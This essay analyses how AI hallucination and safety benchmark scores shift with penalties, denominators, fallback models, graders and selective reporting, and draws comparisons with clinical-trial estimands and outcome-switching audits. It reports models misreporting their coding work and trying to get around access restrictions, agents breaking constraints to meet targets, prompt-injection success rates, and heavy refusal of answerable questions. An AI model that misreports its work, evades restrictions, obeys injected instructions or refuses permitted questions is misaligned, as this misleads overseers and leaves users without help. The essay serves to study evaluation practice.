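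The penalty for wrong answers can determine which model scores higher. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 beats Argon by 68 to 48 on AA-Omniscience. At a penalty of 1 they tie, and at a penalty of 3 Argon wins by 42 to 2. All three comparisons use the same answers, which the models gave under one set of instructions. If the instructions had stated a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 might have abstained more often.

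Models respond to a stated penalty. When Kalai and colleagues announced a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score without the consistency check rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Adding the check improved all four models' scores further. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

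Stating that wrong answers carry no penalty also affects the results. A second comparison used reruns of SimpleQA on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Without a stated rule, o4-mini was more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%. When the instructions said that only correct answers counted and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and led by 21.8% to 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead came from its willingness to guess. Most of GPT-5-mini's added guesses were wrong. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points while its overall error rate rose by 55.9 points, which is nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra correct one.

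### Objections to a stated penalty

Ordinary users don't attach a scoring rule to their questions. A model could learn to obey a stated threshold in tests and still bluff when a customer asks about a tax deadline. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, but argue that testing at several penalties is also worthwhile because it measures whether the model can adjust its caution to the stakes. That is a fair answer, but it means open rubrics should supplement tests of ordinary questions rather than replace them.

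It is also unclear who should set the penalty. The paper points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating the weight limit of a lift, so one penalty can't suit both. If the rule is stated in the question, the model doesn't have to guess the stakes, but a leaderboard still has to choose a penalty for its headline score. A developer free to choose could pick whichever penalty made its model look best. In the comparison above, Anthropic would want a penalty below 1 and Google would want one above 1.

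OpenAI argues that the problem will not disappear as models get more accurate or use search, because some real questions have no available answer and so no model will reach 100% accuracy in ordinary use. This seems right, although errors may become rare enough on many topics that the choice of penalty hardly matters.

Kalai and colleagues think the existing hallucination benchmarks aren't enough, because a few specialised tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks changed. This has begun on a small scale. Artificial Analysis now runs a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, that gives the model an option to decline. But its main index uses a version of the exam that counts only correct answers, and the index's AA-Omniscience component gives accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination.

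People also express doubt by degrees, which makes answers harder to grade. "I would guess 1912, but check" is useful to a historian, but a grader with three or four categories has to treat it as either an attempt or an abstention. The paper acknowledges this problem but does not solve it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions they didn't know how to answer, with replies such as "I don't have reliable information." OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini attempted far more questions and hallucinated more. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* adds that the OpenAI models made errors especially often when they couldn't browse the internet. OpenAI also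 described Claude's accuracy as "low" on questions it answered despite being uncertain.

Either company could have used this to write a flattering headline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model declines 70 of 100 questions, answers 10 correctly and gets 20 wrong, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 30 right and 70 wrong. The cautious model has a much lower error rate across all questions (20% against 70%), but only a slightly lower one among the questions it attempts (67% against 70%). The bold model is three times as accurate across all questions (30% against 10%).

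The denominator of the 70% figure is also unclear. If the figure is a share of the questions the models didn't know the answer to, as the article describes it, the models gave some other kind of response to at least 30% of those questions, and many of those responses were presumably wrong. If it is a share of all the questions in the test, it includes skipped questions that the models might have answered correctly. Claude would look rather rash under the first reading and very cautious under the second.

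Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that the best balance is probably somewhere between the two companies' models, so OpenAI's should refuse more and Anthropic's should answer more. That is plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, but the right balance depends on how serious an error would be, which the penalty in an open rubric makes explicit.

### Claude Fable 5 and the questions it refused

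A model may also fail to answer because a safeguard stops it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate programs called classifiers screened every prompt for material on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while evaluators using the programming interface received a refusal. They could then either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or score the question as a failure.

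Evaluators handled this in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted the answers from Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's own. Opus 4.8 had answered roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index at the time, and Fable 5 came first. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one including the substitute answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. The two scores barely differed on its overall index (75.14% and 74.92%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

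The gap of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the test and answered at most 62.4%. Since it got 55.56% of the whole test right by itself, it was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Even so, a chemist who relied on it alone would have been refused an answer more than a third of the time.

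A third test, Agents' Last Exam, tried to separate the two models' work, but its tasks are long and the switch to Opus 4.8 sometimes happened partway through one. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in, and 22.0% overall. The article also gives a refusal rate of about 35%, but weighting the two pass rates by that figure would give 21.0% overall, so the percentages probably come from different sets of tasks or runs.

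The same issue affects Fable 5.1's scores on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis labels them "Default Fallback", so the 68.4% and 70.0% reflect both Fable 5.1 and whichever model answers when its classifiers flag a question. For cases where no fallback model is available, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that questions blocked by a company's interface may lower a model's scores, although it describes the effect as immaterial.

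*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies must report safety results both with and without their safeguards. Its examples are two older models, GPT-4o and o1. Both scored between 70% and 75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have made them look equally risky. A single score for Fable 5 likewise leaves out either what the model can do or what customers get.

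### How clinical trials count patients who stop treatment

Trials have a very similar problem, because some patients stop taking the drug. Suppose that in the earlier 400-patient blood pressure trial, 40 of the 200 patients assigned to the pill stop taking it because it makes them dizzy. After twelve weeks, blood pressure is under control in 96 of the 160 who continued and 8 of the 40 who stopped. In the placebo group, everyone continues, and blood pressure is under control in 90 of 200, or 45%.

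A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who took the treatment as planned. In this analysis, the pill's success rate is 60% (96/160), 15 percentage points higher than the placebo's. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, whatever they took. The pill's success rate is then 52% (104/200), only 7 percentage points higher than the placebo's.

Statisticians generally distrust the per-protocol figure as the main result because the patients who stop are rarely typical. If the pill mostly makes older people dizzy, the 160 who remain are younger than the placebo group, and the two groups are no longer balanced as they were after randomisation. This is also why the CONSORT flow diagram shows how many patients left each group.

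The error rate among attempts has the same weakness as a per-protocol analysis. It leaves out the questions a model declined, which are mostly the ones that are hard for it. Models that abstain differently are therefore scored on different questions, and the more cautious model has the easier set. Accuracy and the overall error rate resemble intention-to-treat analysis because they keep every question in the denominator. The analogy is imperfect because "I don't know" may be the best response available, while dropping out of a trial is seldom a good result.

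Intention-to-treat analysis also doesn't settle which treatment caused a result. Suppose a patient's blood pressure stays high and a doctor adds a second, established drug. The patient remains in the pill group and the final reading is excellent, but the pill didn't cause it. Opus 4.8 was the equivalent of the second drug in the tests of Fable 5, so a good result there could be due to Opus 4.8.

In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry associations, adopted a guideline, E9(R1), that addresses such cases. It requires a trial to define its estimand, the exact effect it is meant to estimate. The definition covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the statistic that compares the groups, and the handling of "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that change what a measurement means or make it impossible, such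 as a patient stopping the pill or adding a second drug. The guideline describes five ways to handle them, and each has a fairly close counterpart in the Fable 5 dispute.

| Strategy | If a patient adds a second drug | If Opus 4.8 answers for Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final reading anyway | Count the substitute answer | 93.18% |
| Composite | Count the patient as a failure | Count the refusal as a failure | 55.56% |
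| Hypothetical | Estimate the reading without the second drug | Test the model with its classifiers off | Not open to outside testers |
| Principal stratum | Compare only patients who would never need the second drug | Compare models only on questions Fable 5 answers itself | At least 89% |
| While on treatment | Use readings from before the second drug | Score only the work done before the switch | Does not apply to single questions |

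Which of the five is correct depends on the reader's situation. A customer who uses Anthropic's apps receives the substitute answers, so the first row describes that customer's experience. The second row applies to a company that has switched the fallback off. The third matters most to someone worried about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

An AI tester can list the questions that Fable 5 answered itself and score every rival on the same list. Trial researchers can't make an equivalent list of patients, because nobody can tell which placebo patients would have needed the second drug if they had taken the pill. Their estimates for the fourth row therefore rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

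E9(R1) requires the sponsor to make this choice while planning the trial, before anyone has seen the results. Vals AI didn't need such a rule to report honestly, because it published both scores. A developer who quotes only one can choose between second place and 94th, and readers would need a dated plan to know whether the developer chose before seeing the results.

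## Test sets, tools and graders

Two testers who define hallucination the same way and use the same denominator can still get very different rates for the same model. One may ask harder questions, give the model a search engine or use a stricter grader.

### How the choice of questions affects the score

OpenAI made SimpleQA hard because models had become too good at older trivia sets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), hired trainers wrote questions with a single indisputable answer, and most questions had to make GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 hallucinate to qualify. GPT-4o scored below 40% on the finished set. This score is a poor guide to how often GPT-4o misled its users, because OpenAI had left out most of the questions that both models could answer.

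Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 questions typical of what its users ask. Its own model and a rival's each get 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%, but only 40 of those questions are the same. If the developer keeps only the 100 questions its own model got wrong, its model's error rate becomes 100% and the rival's becomes 40%. If it keeps the 160 questions that either model got wrong, both rates are 62.5%.

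SimpleQA may therefore be slightly unfair to OpenAI. The company trained both GPT-4o and its later models, perhaps on similar data, so the later models probably share more of GPT-4o's gaps than Claude or Gemini models do.

Many of the tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also draw on cases that earlier models handled badly or that OpenAI expected to cause trouble.

| Test of Astra | Where the cases come from | Conditions |
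|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Cases from real use that existing models handled less than ideally | No system-level safeguards |
| Fixed jailbreak set | Prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat past GPT models | No production safeguards |
| Users under 18 | Some of the most challenging examples from real use | Under-18 protections on |
| Coding reports | Tasks likely to elicit dishonesty | No standard developer prompt |
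| Gray Swan's prompt-injection test | 1,810 attacks from early 2026 | Safeguards on |

Error rates on such tests overstate what users would see, and the comparison with Sol can also be biased. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's lower scores on the jailbreak set are expected, because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Like the rival in the example above, Astra would probably have part of its lead even if it were no more robust overall.

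OpenAI also ran a test much closer to ordinary work, a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The gap was wider on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra, and it tried to get around barriers such as access restrictions in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. A company choosing a model for routine coding can probably expect an improvement closer to twofold.

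Tests that supply documents avoid having to choose obscure facts, but they can miss other errors. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a model reads case files and drafts documents such as memos. One grader lists possible false statements, and another checks each one against the files. They look for statements that contradict the files and for invented facts about the case, but they don't check citations to case law or statutes. A memo could therefore pass the hallucination check despite citing a nonexistent precedent, which is a serious error in legal work.

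### Search, effort, instructions and safeguards

The effect of web search is easy to misjudge when error rates come from different tests, as with two 2025 figures for GPT-5. OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect with browsing on. Results from Kalai and colleagues imply that GPT-5 got about 44% of SimpleQA questions wrong, presumably without search, since a search engine would find many of the answers. We can't tell how much of this roughly tenfold gap is due to search, because OpenAI's rate is for individual claims in replies to everyday prompts, while the SimpleQA rate is for whole answers to questions chosen for their difficulty.

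Measuring the effect of search requires running the same prompts with and without it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users. The researchers took 401 multiple-choice prompts from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a broader safety test. They ran each prompt through both the ChatGPT website and the API, with search on and off, three times in each condition.

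Search lowered the model's accuracy by as much as 8 percentage points. With search off, the model was less accurate on the website than through the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on reversed that order on one benchmark. In the least consistent condition, the model did not choose the same answer all three times for 21% of prompts. It sometimes refused a prompt in one setting and answered it in another, and the researchers left refusals out of the accuracy figures.

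The study tested one model, and neither benchmark tests knowledge of obscure facts, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 finding that OpenAI's models made more factual errors when they couldn't browse. Search may well help a model find a date but distract it when the right answer is that the prompt gives too little information, as it often is in BBQ.

Reasoning effort also has different effects on different tests. OpenAI found that its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did, possibly because reasoning helped them detect gaps in their knowledge. At the high end, extra effort seems to matter little for factual recall, which makes sense because a model can't work out a fact, such as a birthday, that it never learned. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy on AA-Omniscience is 68% at its maximum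 effort setting and 67% at the next one down.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. In its own products, OpenAI's system prompts include instructions intended to stop models from misrepresenting their work, but OpenAI removed these instructions when it tested Astra for deception. The deception rates it measured are probably higher than those ChatGPT users encounter. They may be more relevant to a company that builds its own product on Astra and writes its own system prompt.

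OpenAI switches safeguards off in many tests because it wants the model's underlying behaviour to meet its standards. That is a sensible goal, since filters can fail. But OpenAI tested the protections for teenagers with safeguards on and the handling of harmful requests with them off, so readers can't use the scores to judge which is the bigger problem in practice.

### Two prompt-injection results for Astra

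In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Attackers given 15 attempts at a Gray Swan scenario had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Allowing 15 attempts in OpenAI's test would raise its 0.21% failure rate to about 3% at most, which is still below 8.5%. The increase would be even smaller if some scenarios were more vulnerable than others, because more of the successes would be repeats on the same scenarios.

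Gray Swan's 8.5% attack success rate within 15 attempts implies a single-attempt rate between 0.6% and 8.5%. The rate is 0.6% if attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally vulnerable, and 8.5% if attacks always work in 8.5% of scenarios and never work in the rest. The table applies this calculation to both models, on the assumption that the earlier score in OpenAI's internal test, 96.23%, is Sol's.

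| Chance that one attempt succeeds | OpenAI's internal test | Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 2.1% to 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

The two tests' results are compatible for Sol, but for Astra even the lowest failure rate that fits Gray Swan's result is nearly three times OpenAI's. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have been harder for Astra, even though Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled, which should have helped. Astra also improved on Sol by different amounts in the two tests. Its failure rate was 18 times lower than Sol's in OpenAI's test, while the attack success rate over 15 attempts was about 3 times lower in Gray Swan's.

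OpenAI's training is a plausible explanation. The company trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red evaluations for the internal test. A model trained against one attacker should do especially well against similar attacks. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, but its attacks were collected in April 2026 or earlier, so an attacker who studied Astra itself might succeed more often.

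A company also needs to know how many attacks its agents will face. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. The 99.79% figure is accurate, but it could make a bank with thousands of agents far too confident.

### When the grader or the test changes

AA-Omniscience has had three graders since its launch in November 2025, and the first two were Google models. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the second with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgement. Artificial Analysis reported that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and that the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2.

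These small changes don't show that hallucination rates were stable. When the grader changed, the hallucination component made up only 4% of the index, so a 20-point fall in a model's hallucination rate would raise its index score by only 0.8 points. Artificial Analysis also changed the graders of two other tests and updated a third test in the same release. The effect on AA-Omniscience alone could have been large or negligible.

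A grader's mistakes distort a model's error rate most when the model makes few errors. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives wrong answers to about 2.2% of the 3,000 questions in the current version, or 66. If a grader wrongly marked just 1% of the other responses as errors, it would add about 29 false errors and raise the rate by nearly half. The same number of mistakes would raise the rate by only about 5% for a model that was wrong 600 times.

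Faulty questions have a similar effect. OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and found real problems with about 3% of them, such as ambiguity or conflicting sources. A model that knew everything could still lose marks on those questions.

Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to generate the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised the set for version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It cautions that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new questions rather than to any decline in the models.

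Argon's net score instead rose from 42 in September to 46 on version 1.1. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 48%, but its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. Removing easy questions can't explain the lower hallucination rate, because the rate's denominator never included questions that Argon answered correctly. The grader was GPT-5.6 Luna both times, so the remaining explanations are the new and corrected questions, or a change in Argon or its settings. Corrections could matter a lot for such a cautious model, since a faulty answer key makes correct answers count as hallucinations.

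Developers may also train on published questions, which would raise their scores without making their models more reliable. When version 1.1 launched, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions. The scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and the average difference was 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions were a fair sample of the whole test. Developers could still train on them later, so the comparison would be worth repeating in a year.

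The best way to connect old and new scores is to run both versions of a test on the same model, which is called a bridging run. Suppose a model scores 40 on the old version and 30 on the new one, and its successor scores 35 on the new one. If the new version is ten points harder for both models, the successor would have scored about 45 on the old version. Without the bridging run, the successor would appear to be worse, because its 35 would be compared with the first model's 40.

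One bridging model may not be enough. Argon's net score rose four points while most models' scores fell, so a correction based on Argon alone would mislead readers about most other models. Testers need several bridging models, including cautious ones and ones that guess freely. If they change the grader and the questions together, they also need to run the new grader on the old questions to separate the effects of the two changes.

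Some of this already happens. Artificial Analysis plots models' net scores on both versions of AA-Omniscience, and Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of models, lists their old and new Intelligence Index totals side by side. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, it re-ran Astra on the new versions and added the results to an appendix of the system card. Prompt re-runs are important because the models change too. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones first released.

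### Whether safety benchmarks agree

Other safety measures have the same problems with names and units. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how each defines its metrics. "Attack success rate" can mean the share of all attacks that work, or a count that merges attacks using the same strategy. Other benchmarks grade the severity of the result or measure how much a defence helps. A high refusal rate is good on a test of harmful requests and bad on a test of harmless ones. Solanke didn't count how often such clashes occur across the catalogue.

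*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks at least rank models in a similar order. It compares 12 models from early 2026 or before on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target and records whether they break ethical, legal or safety constraints to do so. The table shows four of the models, and higher figures mean a model is less safe.

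| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for the worst result on AgentDojo.

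The researchers summarised the agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, they rank the models on each benchmark and add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals bunch together. With m benchmarks and n models, and ignoring a correction for ties,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Across the 11 models with complete results, it was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement about 94% of the time. In fact, four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25, so these four agreed even less than one would expect by chance, though the shortfall could easily be luck.

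The study used only 50 AgentHarm cases and 50 InjecAgent cases per model, and GPT-5.4 graded the AgentHarm results, including its own. InjecAgent barely ranked the models, since ten of the 11 scored zero and Grok failed one case. So many ties could have lowered W, but they don't fully explain the lack of agreement. Without InjecAgent, W recalculated from the published scores is about 0.19, below the 0.33 that three unrelated rankings would average.

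Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Two tests can both have it and still disagree if they measure different things. For example, a patient can have high blood pressure and low cholesterol without either test being wrong. Likewise, a model may refuse to help a criminal and still falsify a record to meet a sales target, so AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench could both be accurate. Their disagreement is a reason not to average them into a single safety score.

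The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more troubling because both test prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 100% on AgentDojo, the worst possible result, and 0% on InjecAgent, the best possible. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo result reflects real vulnerability, because capable agents follow instructions well, including malicious ones. But that doesn't explain why the same agents ignored every malicious instruction in InjecAgent. InjecAgent dates from 2024, and developers may have since trained their models to resist attacks like those in it. Each benchmark may accurately measure resistance to its own attacks, but at least one is a poor measure of resistance to prompt injection in general.

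Consistent results don't prove that a test measures what it should, either. AgentDojo ranked models similarly across four of its simulated workplaces, with pairwise correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. This is evidence of reliability, meaning that a test gives similar results when repeated. But a reliable test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high. One of five benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) called reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity.

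Even if benchmarks agreed, they might not be valid. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed, 24 measure safety without measuring usefulness. An agent that refused every task could get an excellent score on many of them, so their results would agree even though the agent did nothing useful. Solanke highlights a partial remedy, the NESSiE benchmark, which gives a model credit only if it both withholds forbidden information and provides the information it is allowed to share.

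Better evidence would come from checking whether models with worse scores cause more harm in use. Li, Fung and colleagues found no benchmark that had been validated against data on real incidents. The industry developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed said they relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own safety decisions, rather than on published benchmarks. Outsiders rarely see those logs, so for now the companies that build the models are best placed to find out which benchmarks predict harm.

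## Outcome switching and selective reporting

Differences in definitions, test sets and graders can produce conflicting figures even when testers publish everything they measure. But developers see their results before they publish them, so they can drop a disappointing test, rerun it, or emphasize a better one. Drug companies have the same opportunity, and medical researchers have spent more than twenty years comparing trial reports with the plans behind them.

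### Switches, declared changes and corrections

Suppose the company testing the blood pressure pill names average systolic pressure after twelve weeks as its primary outcome. The pill looks better than the placebo after four weeks, but not after twelve. The company publishes the four-week result as the trial's main finding and never mentions the original plan. This is outcome switching, or reporting different outcomes from those specified in advance without saying so. A company can also do this by dropping a measurement, adding a new one, or moving the primary outcome to a minor place in the report.

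Some honest practices look much like outcome switching from outside. If the manufacturer recalls the blood pressure monitors in week ten, and the company explains in its report that it had to use the four-week readings instead, that is a declared change. If the company finds that someone typed readings into the wrong column, and republishes the same outcome with the right numbers, it has made a correction. If it notices fewer headaches among patients on the pill and reports this as an unplanned observation for a later trial to test, it has an exploratory finding.

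To prove outcome switching, a critic needs a dated record of the original plan and a report that departs from it without disclosing the change. Trial registries supply many of these records. Selective reporting is a broader term for deciding what to publish after seeing the results. A company that runs ten trials and publishes only the best two has reported selectively, even if both reports follow their protocols.

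### Why the best of several results misleads

If the pill does nothing and the company tests twenty independent outcomes, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. Half of these false positives would favour the placebo, so the chance of at least one that favours the pill is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. With a single primary outcome, that chance would be 2.5%. Real outcomes are correlated, because a patient with low blood pressure at four weeks will often still have it at twelve, so the true chance lies between 2.5% and 40%.

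A statistician can correct for testing twenty outcomes by using a stricter threshold of 0.25% for each, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. But nobody can correct for outcomes they don't know about, which is why Ben Goldacre, an Oxford researcher, argued in *Make journals report clinical trials properly* (2016) that researchers who switch outcomes without explanation break the assumptions of their own statistical tests.

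AI developers seldom base safety claims on significance tests, but they can still choose which noisy scores to report. A score's standard error is how far it typically falls from the true value by chance. If a tester measures the same quantity several times and publishes only the most favorable result, the expected error in the published score grows with the number of attempts. The table assumes independent measurements with normally distributed errors.

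| Number of measurements | Expected distance of the best one from the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 5 | 1.16 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors |
| 20 | 1.87 standard errors |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors |

Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 4.2%, and a developer measures it ten times with 500 fresh questions each time. The standard error of each measurement is about 0.9 percentage points, so the lowest of the ten rates will be around 2.8%. The developer could publish that rate, which is a real result but a third lower than the true one. Averaging all ten runs would instead reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points.

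Rerunning the same 500 questions would usually give more similar results, because they would differ only through randomness in the model and the grader. But a developer who also tries different harnesses, effort settings or grading instructions has a wider range of results to choose from.

### What the audits of clinical trials found

Until 2004, most direct evidence for this kind of bias in medicine came from individual cases. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) used the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, which had approved 274 randomised trials in 1994 and 1995. They found published results for 102 of the trials, in 122 articles, and compared the articles with the trial protocols.

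Eighty-two of the trials named a primary outcome in the protocol or an article. In 51 of these (62%), the protocol and articles disagreed in a major way, even when formal amendments were counted as part of the protocol. Investigators demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials, omitted one from the articles in 20, promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12, and in 11 introduced a primary outcome that the protocol didn't mention. Some trials had more than one of these discrepancies. None of the articles acknowledged the changes.

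The evidence is mixed on whether investigators made these changes to get better results. The changes favoured statistically significant primary outcomes in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14. In another 11 they went both ways, and in 10 the direction was unclear. Chan and colleagues point out that a sponsor may prefer a non-significant result, for example when the outcome is a side effect, and that investigators might drop a significant result because it favoured the rival treatment. These explanations are reasonable, but they make it hard to infer a motive from the direction of a change.

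The evidence of bias is stronger for outcomes in general. For outcomes measuring a treatment's benefits, the odds that an article reported the result fully, with enough data to pool it with other trials, were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant results as for non-significant ones. That would be the ratio if, for example, articles fully reported 71% of significant outcomes but only 50% of the others. For harms, the odds ratio was 4.7, but this estimate is rough because it comes from just 18 trials (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 12.0).

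Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the documents for their trials showed that they had. Some may have forgotten after several years, but whatever the reason, asking investigators what they left out is a poor substitute for checking the trial's plan.

In *COMPare*, a team at Oxford (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015, aiming to correct the record while the trials were still news. For each of the 67 trials, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. One researcher compared the plan with the report, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. This took between one and seven hours per trial. When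 they found undeclared discrepancies, they wrote to the journal.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

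CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, yet 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter. That figure makes the problem sound worse than it was, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter, and the trials had planned about twelve each. More seriously, 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome entirely. The reports also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

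The team counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, whatever the reason. It chose not to judge motives or whether a switch had made a treatment look better. The audit therefore measures how often trial reports did not disclose a departure from the plan, and is little help in estimating how many patients received worse treatment as a result.

Later evidence suggests that discrepancies are common well beyond these five journals. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) combined 70 audits covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the audits didn't record whether the authors had disclosed the change, so the true rate of outcome switching is probably lower.

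### The replies from editors and investigators

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong", and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They thought Goldacre's Oxford team was treating every change to a trial as bad science. The team answered that CONSORT allows investigators to change outcomes if they report and explain the change. The team was clearly right, because readers should be told about a change even when a flaw in the plan justifies it.

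The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and didn't have room for every secondary outcome. The Oxford team pointed out that trial reports each had room for several unplanned outcomes. The journal also argued that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol. Its readers were better able to do this than most, since it had made a pre-trial protocol available for 19 of its 22 trials. But checking one article can take up to seven hours, and few doctors will spend that long on it.

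In a companion paper with the same main title, Goldacre and colleagues describe the replies of 20 research teams to the 23 published letters. The most interesting objection came from the investigators in the PATHWAY-2 trial, who argued that they had published their analysis plan before they locked the data and learned which patients had received which treatment. This is a good defence against the charge of cherry-picking, because investigators who don't know which patients received a drug can't easily choose the outcome that makes it look best.

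Investigators who change an outcome before the results are known still need to disclose the change, because readers can't give them credit for the timing if they don't know that the outcome changed. The Oxford team found that PATHWAY-2 had different outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov in February and July 2015, and that neither set matched the protocol from June. CONSORT's rule covers any change after a trial starts, whether or not the investigators have seen the results.

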